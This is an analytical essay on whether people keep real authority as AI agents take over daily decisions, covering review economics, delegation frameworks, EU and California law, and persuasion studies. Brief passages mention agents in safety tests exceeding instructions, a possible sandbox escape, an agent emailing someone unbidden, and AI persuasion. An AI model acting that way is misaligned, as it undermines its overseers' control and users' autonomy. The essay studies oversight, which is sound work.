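In the off-switch game, the plan already has a fixed value to the owner, and the only difficulty is finding it out. People often don't have settled preferences. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, which affects where it is safe to walk. Asking that person how deep the lugs should be is useless until someone explains why depth matters.

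Saracay and colleagues distinguish features that people can describe when asked, such as price, from those they need to see examples of and those they need explained. In a small study that asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After seeing examples, people could state a preference 85% of the time, and after an explanation, 75% of the time.

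They then tested five leading AI models with simulated shoppers who began with only a few preferences and could form more during the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it knew all the preferences from the start. When it had to help the shopper form preferences, they ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model did better than 56% with clothes, films or books. The models could search well enough, but they taught the shoppers too little about the options. Developers can probably train models to do this better.

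Even so, each simulated shopper had a right answer from the beginning, and real people may not. Suppose the bakery owner has never thought seriously about supplying cafés. If the agent shows them three sites for a second branch, they may start to imagine a new shop and come to want one. If they first spend a morning delivering bread to a café and enjoy talking to the cooks, they may want to supply cafés instead.

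The agent might forecast both reactions perfectly, but it couldn't tell from them what the owner wants, because the owner doesn't want either yet. It would also have to decide which experience to offer first, and so would help shape the wish it was supposed to serve. Keswani and colleagues raise a similar problem with people who change their minds about who should get a kidney. An AI should probably ignore a change that comes from tiredness and respect one that comes from reflection, but the choices alone don't show what caused the change.

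This gives people a better reason to stay involved than comparative advantage does. Bau describes wanting something well as work, which includes understanding what a choice would lead to and noticing afterwards whether the result was what you had in mind. An owner who never visits a site or tastes a new loaf may never find out what else they could care about. But the owner could do all this without directing the bakery. The agent could arrange the morning at the café, ask the owner how it went and use the answer to plan the next five years.

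## What pushes organisations to hand over daily decisions, and what holds them back?

A bakery owner who enjoys choosing the cakes can keep doing so as long as the shop can afford it, but a large company with shareholders and rivals may find it too expensive to keep people in its daily decisions. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on human checks of AI decisions or lose to others that did. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, replied in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025) that this reflects "a failure of imagination". Who is right probably depends on the decision, because a human check may cost more than it saves on a flour order but be worth the money on a decision about a factory.

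### When does a human check pay for itself?

Suppose a person reviews an AI agent's decisions before they take effect. Leaving aside any good decisions that the reviewer wrongly rejects, the review pays for itself if

*q* × *k* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the agent's decision is bad, *k* is the share of bad decisions the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from a bad decision, and *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay.

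Suppose a bakery chain's agent gets 5% of its decisions wrong. A bad flour order loses $200, and a manager would catch 80% of the bad orders, so checking each order saves $8 on average. If each check takes $10 of the manager's time, the chain should stop checking orders. A bad lease loses $200,000. Even if the manager would catch only half of the bad leases, checking each lease saves $5,000 on average, so the chain should be willing to spend $1,000 on each check.

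If the agent improves and gets only 0.5% of its decisions wrong, checking a lease is worth $500 and no longer pays either. High stakes justify human review only until the agent becomes reliable enough. Liability can make review worthwhile again. If a bad lease could also cost the chain $800,000 in damages, checking it would be worth $2,500, enough to justify the manager's time.

Checking is also an obvious place to save money, because it makes up much of the remaining human work. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick compares the time a task takes a person with the time needed to request, wait for and evaluate an AI's attempts. Suppose a task takes a person an hour and each AI attempt takes 20 minutes, 15 of them for checking. If half the attempts succeed, the person needs two on average, or 40 minutes. If nearly all succeed, the person needs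 about 20 minutes, 15 of them spent checking work that is nearly always right.

Sometimes there is no time for a person to check an AI's decision. According to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide to launch nuclear weapons, or that it shouldn't help intercept incoming missiles. He found it harder to say how sure an AI would have to be before acting against a plane that seems to be on its way to bomb South Korea, when there is no time to ask a person.

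Most companies face nothing like that, but they do have competitors. If those competitors drop their checks and cut prices by 1%, a supermarket that earns 2% on its sales loses about half its profit if it matches the price cut but keeps its checks. A drug company that earns 20% loses only about a twentieth, so it can afford to keep checking for longer. The pressure should therefore be strongest where profit margins are thin. Most public bodies have no rivals, but budgets and backlogs can put pressure on them too.

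### Who has given AI the final say?

The clearest recent examples come from software. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, One Useful Thing, 2026) describes a "Software Factory" at the company StrongDM, where the rules are that no human writes the code and no human reviews it, though people still decide what to build.

OpenAI gave a much larger group of agents similar freedom to work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni* (2026), the agents sent one another about 2.7 million messages and reached a result in 88 hours. OpenAI chose the objectives, but the agents averaged more than eight messages a second, so nobody could have approved each step.

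Practice is more mixed for decisions about people. Some bank staff already have to explain loan refusals made by software, while people at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation before dismissing anyone. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Such a tool might only draw up a rota or score performance, so the survey is better evidence of how many firms could hand over decisions than of how many have done so.

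Governments can also make a handover look larger than it is. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts. But Rama remained responsible for the system, and its title is poor evidence that it makes the decisions.

Other handovers are too small for anyone to announce. When Timothy Lee tried the coding agent Claude Code, it asked for permission to run commands he often didn't understand. He soon got tired of approving them and gave it blanket permission for many common ones, though a survey would probably still have counted him as a human in the loop.

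There is clear evidence that companies have let AI decide how to do a job, especially when they can test the result, but much less evidence that they have let it decide which jobs are worth doing.

### Will organisations change slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against a rapid handover in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society only as fast as people and organisations could adapt. Factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI. Companies would want this control because poorly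 controlled AI would make too many expensive mistakes, and regulation could strengthen that incentive.

The commercial part of this argument weakens as agents improve, just as checking the bakery chain's leases stopped being worthwhile. The part about organisations seems to hold up better. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), Mollick reports that executives in several industries told him the same story: a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, and the rest of the company can't cope with them. These teams get in the way of the legal, marketing and sales departments and cause bitter political fights. One large company has an AI council that meets a few times a quarter and has to approve every set of reusable instructions for its agents. A new way of doing a job there could take weeks to approve, even if an agent could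 then do the job in minutes.

Slow organisations delay a handover but don't necessarily prevent one. A new company has no existing departments to resist the change, so it can be built around agents from the start, much as a new factory could be built around electric motors. If an established firm needs ten years to reorganise, such a rival might take its customers in five. Newcomers can do this more easily in software than in medicine, where they also need licences, insurance and patients willing to trust them.

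Narayanan's later work puts more weight on what developers ought to build. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan argue that nothing in the technology itself makes full automation inevitable. They want researchers to develop agents that show their intermediate steps, respond quickly enough for a real conversation and accept steering while they work. They complain that the usual human in the loop is "just standing at the starting line and then waiting at the finish line". They add that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration after full automation disappointed them.

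Competition may favour having people contribute only at the start and end of the work, even though they dislike this arrangement. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research by John Horton and Peyman Shahidi, who found that grouping tasks together and involving people in this way is most efficient. A company that let people steer throughout would need some other benefit to make up for the lost time, such as better products or staff who stay longer. The same institute reports some hopeful evidence from Renee Gosline, who found that well-placed friction, meaning deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think, improved results with little loss of efficiency.

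### Supervising agents like employees

Timothy Lee thinks companies can get most of the benefits of AI agents without giving up control, because they already know how to supervise people who might make mistakes or pursue their own interests. For example, they follow the principle of least privilege, giving employees only the access their jobs require, such as a key to one office rather than the whole building.

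Limiting access to what a task requires should work even better for agents than for people. An employee does many different jobs in a week, so an employer can't easily predict what they will need. But a company can make a separate copy of an agent for every task, run it in a virtual machine with only the relevant files, and delete the copy if the result is bad. Programmers can also limit the damage from bad code that passes its tests by releasing it to 1% of users first, watching what happens, and restoring the old version if necessary.

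For larger decisions, organisations tend to write a proposal and let the people affected review it before acting. Timothy Lee expects this to survive even if AI writes the proposals, because the speed of physical work will still limit how fast they can be carried out. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes and builders need two years to put it up, skipping a month's review would save only 4% of the time. This contrasts with the company where review came to take up 92% of the time needed to decide on a new product.

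He also doubts that rivals will force banks, hospitals or aircraft makers to stop reviewing decisions. Many of these organisations could already move much faster with less bureaucracy, but they choose to keep it because a serious mistake could bring lawsuits or ruin their reputation, and because managers don't get fired for holding too many meetings.

This argument is convincing for factories, but an agent can change a bakery's prices instantly, and most day-to-day decisions are more like pricing. Timothy Lee accepts much of this, since he wants agents to do routine work and people to make the strategic decisions. If he is right, organisations may keep people in charge of a few large decisions about what to pursue, while agents set most subgoals and assign most tasks.

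Even the large choices are safe only if the people reviewing them contribute something. Timothy Lee argues that they can, because an AI can't know everything that matters to them. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise that she forgot to mention an important aim, and a contractor may know something that nobody has written down. This is a good reason to show people a plan, especially as they may not know what they want until they see it. However, one reader of the essay objected that human approval protects people only if the AI can't persuade them to approve its plans, and that it could persuade them just by making reliably good plans. The bakery owner stopped looking closely for that reason.

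The same reader thought that a sufficiently capable agent could break out of its virtual machine. According to One Useful Thing, agents in 2026 safety tests went well beyond their instructions and affected outside organisations. Timothy Lee doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so he is more confident in these limits than someone who does. Even if the limits hold, they don't direct an agent's work. For example, a bakery's agent with no power to sign a lease can't open a branch, but it can still set every price in the shop.

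### Do company directors have to decide anything?

Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires every corporate director to be a natural person, so an AI can't join the board. But it can write the board's papers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and experts.

Delaware's courts have occasionally required directors to do more than formally approve a decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without properly looking into its value. The next year the legislature let companies protect their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, as long as they act in good faith. Directors who approved everything an AI recommended would therefore have only a weak reason to study its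 recommendations, so the natural-person rule by itself keeps formal authority with people but does very little else.

### What European law adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does more to protect real authority. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk category includes software for assigning tasks and for evaluating, promoting or dismissing staff, and organisations that use such software must appoint competent people to oversee it.

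None of these duties applied in early December 2026. Days before they were due to start, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for workplace software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A company that installs rota software in November 2027 might therefore be able to use it for years without complying. Where Article 14 applies, it will ensure that somebody can overrule the AI, but it won't ensure that they have enough time to find a reason to do so.

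The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers fewer people, mainly those who get work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must let the people who oversee automated decisions override them, and may not punish anyone for doing so. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so it is too early to judge the results.

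The protection for overseers matters because people whose jobs are safe are freer to object than the recruiters who had to defend every disagreement with their software. The directive therefore gives people some real authority over whether a courier loses their account, though an app can still assign deliveries.

### Who may dismiss a worker in California?

From 1 July 2027, California's No Robo Bosses Act will forbid employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision (National Law Review, *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). That person can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses. If they can't corroborate the output, or find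 it misleading, the employer may not use the output.

If an AI manager in California recommended dismissing someone for lateness, a person would have to check the clock-in records or talk to colleagues, not just sign off. But the reviewer may use the same data as the AI, so both could repeat an error in the records. The law also doesn't define "primarily", so a manager who glances at the AI's score and adds a sentence of their own might claim to have relied mainly on their own judgement.

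Earlier proposals would have preserved more human authority. One version of the bill required an independent human investigation even when an automated system had only assisted in a dismissal, according to a California Legislature analysis. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 also covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom called its restrictions "overly broad" and objected to requiring businesses to give notice of even the most innocuous tools. The narrower law lets employers use AI to assign all the work, as long as a person confirms the dismissals.

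Another new California law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. It protects more of doctors' daily work from being handed to AI than the No Robo Bosses Act does for managers. Neither law is entirely secure, because the federal government wants to limit states' power to regulate AI. Its possible methods include lawsuits, new federal legislation and withholding funds, according to Mondaq's *Legislation Limits AI Use In California Workplace Decisions*.

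### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He proposed it for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

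The compact is still only a proposal, so it doesn't yet protect anyone's authority. Its first aim is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The bakery's agent could meet this aim while making every decision in the shop. At the 2025 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for a similar compact under which "the ultimate responsibility for decision-making always remains with humans", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. People can be responsible for decisions they didn't make, so this compact could also leave the decisions themselves to an agent.

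An agreement that bound every country could still weaken the pressure to drop human checks, but it looks hard to reach. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) notes that the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were non-binding. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It is also unclear whether governments would know what to require. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

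### Making approval harder to give

Most of these laws require someone to approve a decision without making sure they understand it. Schulman suggests designing the AI to require that understanding. Before any consequential action, such as a large payment or a dismissal, the AI would have to get approval from a person who understands the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits. The AI might need to teach them the background first, and even quiz them. Schulman calls this a leash, but admits that the word is slightly wrong because the AI would enforce the limit itself.

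For example, if the bakery's agent proposed dismissing someone, it might ask the owner how the employee had explained the late arrivals and who would work on Sundays afterwards. The owner couldn't approve the dismissal without being able to answer. Schulman thinks developers could start on this with present methods. It would be useful now, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or shares a password is harder for a fraudster to exploit.

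Schulman concedes that the idea is "deeply flawed". It would slow things down, so there would be a lot of pressure to get rid of it. Schulman worries even more about regulators getting involved, because every occupation would have a reason to lobby for rules that stop AI from doing its work. Schulman says New York's subway trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. Similar rules in every industry could remove many of the benefits of AI.

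The quiz also has a weakness that Schulman doesn't mention. It tests only whether the owner understands the case the agent presented. The bakery owner could get full marks on the three sites for a second branch without knowing anything about the forty the agent rejected. It would help if the agent also had to explain the best option it left out, and if someone else wrote some of the questions.

Deciding which actions are consequential is difficult too. No single change in the price of a croissant is important enough for a lesson and a quiz, but a year of small increases could turn a neighbourhood bakery into an expensive one. The rule would have to cover cumulative changes as well as single actions. And if each lesson takes an hour, an owner can fit in five a week, but a manager whose agents need fifty couldn't keep up, so either the lessons would get shorter or fewer actions would count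 as consequential.

### An agent that decides when to involve people

Ethan Mollick and Lilach Mollick propose that agents involve people for more than permission. They call a business like StrongDM's a "dark factory", because machines do so much of the work that the lights could be off. Their alternative is a "Twilight Factory", in which agents still do most of the work but contact people when that would make both the people and the agents better. It would have an orchestrator to organise the work and a facilitator agent to decide when to involve someone.

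The most obvious time to involve a person is when an agent needs approval. In One Useful Thing, Mollick argues that agents shouldn't decide on their own to spend money, contact outsiders or open sensitive material. But Mollick also thinks that much of what makes work valuable depends on people having a say and discovering things they didn't expect. A facilitator agent at the bakery might notice that another agent was about to compare sites for a branch, and arrange for the owner to spend a morning at a café first. The owner would then have a chance to change the agenda, which would be too late to do once an agent asked for approval of one of three sites.

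Present models may not be good enough at this. Mollick writes in One Useful Thing that they tend to treat people only as those who start a task or give permission, and that they go back to whoever started the task when they should look for the right person. Google researchers put an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. It got a lot of useful work done, but it bothered senior people with minor problems. When someone casually asked how a poster was coming along, it shared a draft that the poster's owner hadn't wanted anyone to see. In a test by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, AI often gave in to a teammate who pushed hard for their own interests at the team's expense, and a facilitator that did the same would mostly consult whoever complained loudest.

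Better training could correct these faults, but the facilitator would still have a great deal of power because it would choose which decisions people heard about. A facilitator rewarded for finishing work quickly would probably learn to ask people less often. A company could guard against this by having people examine a random sample of the decisions that the facilitator never raised. Staff could also list subjects that it must always bring to them, even when doing so delays the work.

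### Setting the limits in advance

Mollick once asked two agents for help with a task, and one unexpectedly emailed a colleague because he had previously given it permission to send email. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to avoid such surprises. Agents could have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, such as drafting an email. For high-stakes work, they would get permission only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate, and would lose it when they finished. An agent that passed part of the job to another could pass on only the permissions that part required.

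The DeepMind proposal would also limit the demands on people's attention. Overseers who get too many requests start approving them without thinking, so the system should let unimportant or predictable work through and require a written justification only when something is uncertain or unexpected. For chains in which one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, the proposal includes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person.

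A firebreak puts a price on human approval. An agent can't pay damages, so presumably its supplier or an insurer would have to. If insuring a decision costs $50 and asking a person costs $100, the agent will go ahead without asking. People would stay involved mainly where agents were unreliable or mistakes were expensive, as with the bakery chain's leases.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recognises that a person can remain in the chain just to take the blame. The paper calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A manager who signs 200 dismissals a day on an AI's advice would be in this position. The paper also warns that careful verification costs money and could become a luxury. A small bakery might then supervise its agent less closely than a bank does, even though the bakery's owner has more of their own savings at risk.

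According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage of MIT proposes that organisations write an "Agent Charter" setting out what an agent may decide alone and what it must refer to a person. Schrage gives the example of a finance director who is exhausted at midnight and wants to clear seventeen open decisions. An agent told to clear them would do so, even though the director might have wanted to think some of them over the next morning. To prevent this, Schrage would add "Reflective Escrow", which holds each proposed decision and its reasons so that a person can review them before the agent acts, though this would work only if the director couldn't switch it off at midnight.

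*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by what they leave for the user to do. The essay describes five roles, which would affect the decision about the bakery's second branch as follows:

| Owner's role | How the decision would work |
|---|---|
| Operator | The owner plans the search and compares the sites, and the agent helps when asked |
| Collaborator | The owner and the agent divide the work, and the owner can take over any part of it |
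| Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the search, and asks what the owner wants along the way |
| Approver | The agent chooses a site and asks the owner to sign the lease |
| Observer | The agent opens the branch, and the owner can only read its records or switch it off |

The owner loses most of their real authority when they become an approver. In the essay's example, an agent preparing a report asks a consultant what the report should look like, but gives an approver a format to confirm. The approver can refuse and see other formats, but the agent decides which ones to offer.

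*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats an agent's level of autonomy as a choice its developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A highly capable agent could still consult its user at every stage. The essay suggests that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To test an agent, they would first let it work alone, then gradually add human help until it succeeded. The essay acknowledges that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none, so the difference between the top two levels could be small in practice.

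With a certificate, the bakery owner would know how much say to expect, but would still have to compete with the shop across the street. If customers care mainly about price, a bakery whose agent consults its owner may lose business to one whose owner only watches. The owner could remain a consultant for much longer if the law or insurers set the same maximum level of autonomy for both shops' agents.

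## If people still set the ultimate goals, does losing daily direction matter?

A legal limit on the agent's autonomy could keep the bakery owner involved, but the owner may not want one. The agent already provides a secure income and a well-liked shop, and the owner may be glad to no longer have to think about details such as flour.

The owner could still lose out in three ways. The agent might make them worse off, for example by taking hidden risks. They might lose autonomy and end up living by choices or values that aren't really theirs. Or they might lose political power, their share of influence over the rules everyone lives under. A person can suffer one of these losses without the others. A rich child whose parents decide everything is well off but not autonomous, while the subject of an easy-going king may run their own life without having any say in the laws.

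### Delegation that people already accept

People often hand important decisions to others, usually without being wronged. A patient who wants to walk without pain leaves the operation to a surgeon. Shareholders own a company but don't choose its products. A parent may put money in trust for a child's education and let a trustee decide how to invest it. The trust is most like the bakery, because the parent sets the purpose and the trustee decides how to serve it.

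Most employees never chose their employer's goals, and many don't choose their own tasks. If AI took over running a supermarket chain, the cashiers would lose little control, because they had little to begin with. With agents to help them, they might even gain some control over their lives outside work. Managers, owners and the self-employed would lose the most.

Good delegation also frees time. Suppose setting the rota and prices and placing orders takes the bakery owner 20 hours a week. An owner who spends those hours baking or with family instead has exchanged choices they didn't much care about for ones they do. An owner who enjoys running the business could keep some of the decisions, as long as the shop can afford it.

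Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) agree in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. Losing a skill is not harmful in itself either, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. But doctors have power that could harm patients, because they control both the medicines and much of what patients understand about their own health. Medicine deals with this by training doctors in ethics and requiring them to respect patients' wishes.

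### What makes it safe to delegate?

Patients have other protections. An AI agent's owner would keep some of them, and citizens of a country whose government relied on AI would keep fewer.

| | Patient with a surgeon | Owner with an AI agent | Citizen whose government relies on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they leave? | Usually, until the operation starts | Yes, if another agent can use the bakery's records | Only by emigrating |
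| Can they understand the decision? | The main risks and alternatives | What the agent explains and the owner has time to check | Often not |
| Can they get rival advice? | A second opinion | An agent from another developer | Opposition parties, journalists and courts |
| Can they dismiss whoever decides? | Yes | Yes, at some cost | They can vote out ministers, but perhaps not the system |

The owner can have a real choice without being able to run the bakery alone, just as patients can change surgeons without knowing how to operate. That choice depends on how good the next-best agent is and how hard it is to switch. A new agent could take over in a day if the owner holds the records of customers, recipes and past prices, but it would start with nothing if the supplier holds them. A right to take the records elsewhere might therefore protect the owner better than a duty to sign off on every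 decision.

But switching agents helps the owner's income more than their say in the business, because the next agent may also make all the decisions.

A second opinion should become cheaper, though it will help less if the second agent shares the first one's blind spots. Punishment is harder to replace. A surgeon can lose their licence, and a court can remove a trustee who puts their own interests first, but an AI agent has no career to ruin, so any penalty has to fall on its supplier. Trustees must also keep accounts and be loyal to the beneficiaries, and the law could impose similar duties on companies that supply agents.

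### Can people have control without making the decisions?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of control that doesn't depend on who makes each decision. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the two philosophers were responding mainly to the debate about autonomous weapons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They set two conditions instead:

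- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

The bakery's agent could meet the tracking condition without asking the owner anything for months. If the owner came to care more about being liked than about income, the agent would respond, for example by cutting prices or giving unsold bread to a shelter. If it carried on as before, the owner would have lost control, even if they still approved the prices every evening.

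Tracing is harder to satisfy. The owner has stopped following the business closely, and the supplier's engineers understand the model but have never heard of this bakery, so perhaps nobody knows enough to take responsibility for the whole. The problem gets worse when the agent passes work to other agents.

Losing daily direction matters less when the goal is simple. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. Nobody had to understand every move, because everyone agreed on what counted as winning. A bakery owner who wants several things at once has no such agreed measure of success.

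On this definition, losing daily direction doesn't necessarily mean losing control. But the owner has to be able to tell whether the agent is still responding to the owner's reasons, and those reasons have to remain the owner's own.

### When people ask Claude what to think

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might weaken people's hold on their own beliefs, values or actions. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might tell them that the forest is only scrubland. It might press them into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't their view. Or it might write them a letter to the authorities that misstates their position.

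Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The rate of moderate or severe risk ranged from about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle to under 1% in those about software.

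These figures measure the risk of harm, and a patient listening to a doctor would run a similar risk. Signs of actual harm were much rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, or about 270, they had acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then regretted it and felt the words weren't theirs.

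The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice don't go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. Claude's were within one step of the human raters' over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four steps.

The study found no clear case of someone adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. This offers limited reassurance, because someone whose values have shifted may have no regrets to express.

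People's approval is also a poor guide. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Those who had acted against their values gave worse ratings than usual, but those who had adopted false beliefs gave better ones. Training models to earn good ratings could therefore encourage the problem. Anthropic's training seemed more neutral, because a model that scores answers during training neither favoured nor discouraged risky replies to 360 invented prompts. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, the risky share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed or different people started leaving ratings.

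The differences between subjects suggest that autonomy depends less on how many decisions people hand over than on which ones. An owner could let an agent place a thousand flour orders without losing any autonomy, but might lose some by letting it write a single letter to their spouse.

### Following advice without feeling better

People often act on what an AI tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

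Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Giving the AI personal details about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the stakes made no clear difference.

Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight afterwards, but there was no difference by the follow-up. The advice had changed what many people did, apparently without making their lives better or worse on average. The trial relied on people's own reports and didn't compare the AI with a friend or a professional adviser.

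Following advice doesn't in itself reduce a person's autonomy. If someone wants a better relationship with their sister, asks how to apologise and then apologises, they have acted on their own wish. People also seem to consider the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications.

More worryingly, Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that participants were more cautious when the stakes were high. The owner in Aghion and Tirole's model looks more closely when more depends on the decision, which is much of what makes delegating safe. Participants may have had little reason for caution, since only 0.09% of the AI's messages were potentially harmful and a filter removed those. But people who get used to good advice may not notice when it gets worse.

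### Can an AI change what people want?

An agent that talks to its owner every day for years might change the owner's mind as well as carry out their wishes. AI is persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had weeks to prepare.

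The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In another test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

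The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages written at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

Other experiments found similar effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on what people did as well as what they thought.

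But the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that never announces its purpose also seems to persuade people very little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Kalla and colleagues gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

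That experiment is the closest to an agent slowly changing its owner's mind, and the result is encouraging. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world. Still, the bakery's agent would discuss the bakery with its owner every day, far more often than most people discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

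Changing someone's mind doesn't always reduce their autonomy. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If the agent shows the owner accurate figures and the owner decides to supply cafés, the decision is still the owner's.

Much of AI's persuasive power does appear to come from evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI was much less successful at talking people out of conspiracy theories when researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned argument. Warning participants that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which covered 60 British policy issues, a chatbot became less persuasive when people could read its exact instructions and learn what it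 was trying to do, while a simple label had little effect.

These results may be compatible. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to argue for one side is a good reason to discount its arguments for a policy, but a weaker reason to doubt a fact that anyone can check. Similarly, the bakery owner might benefit more from knowing that the agent's supplier earns a commission on flour than from a notice that the agent is an AI.

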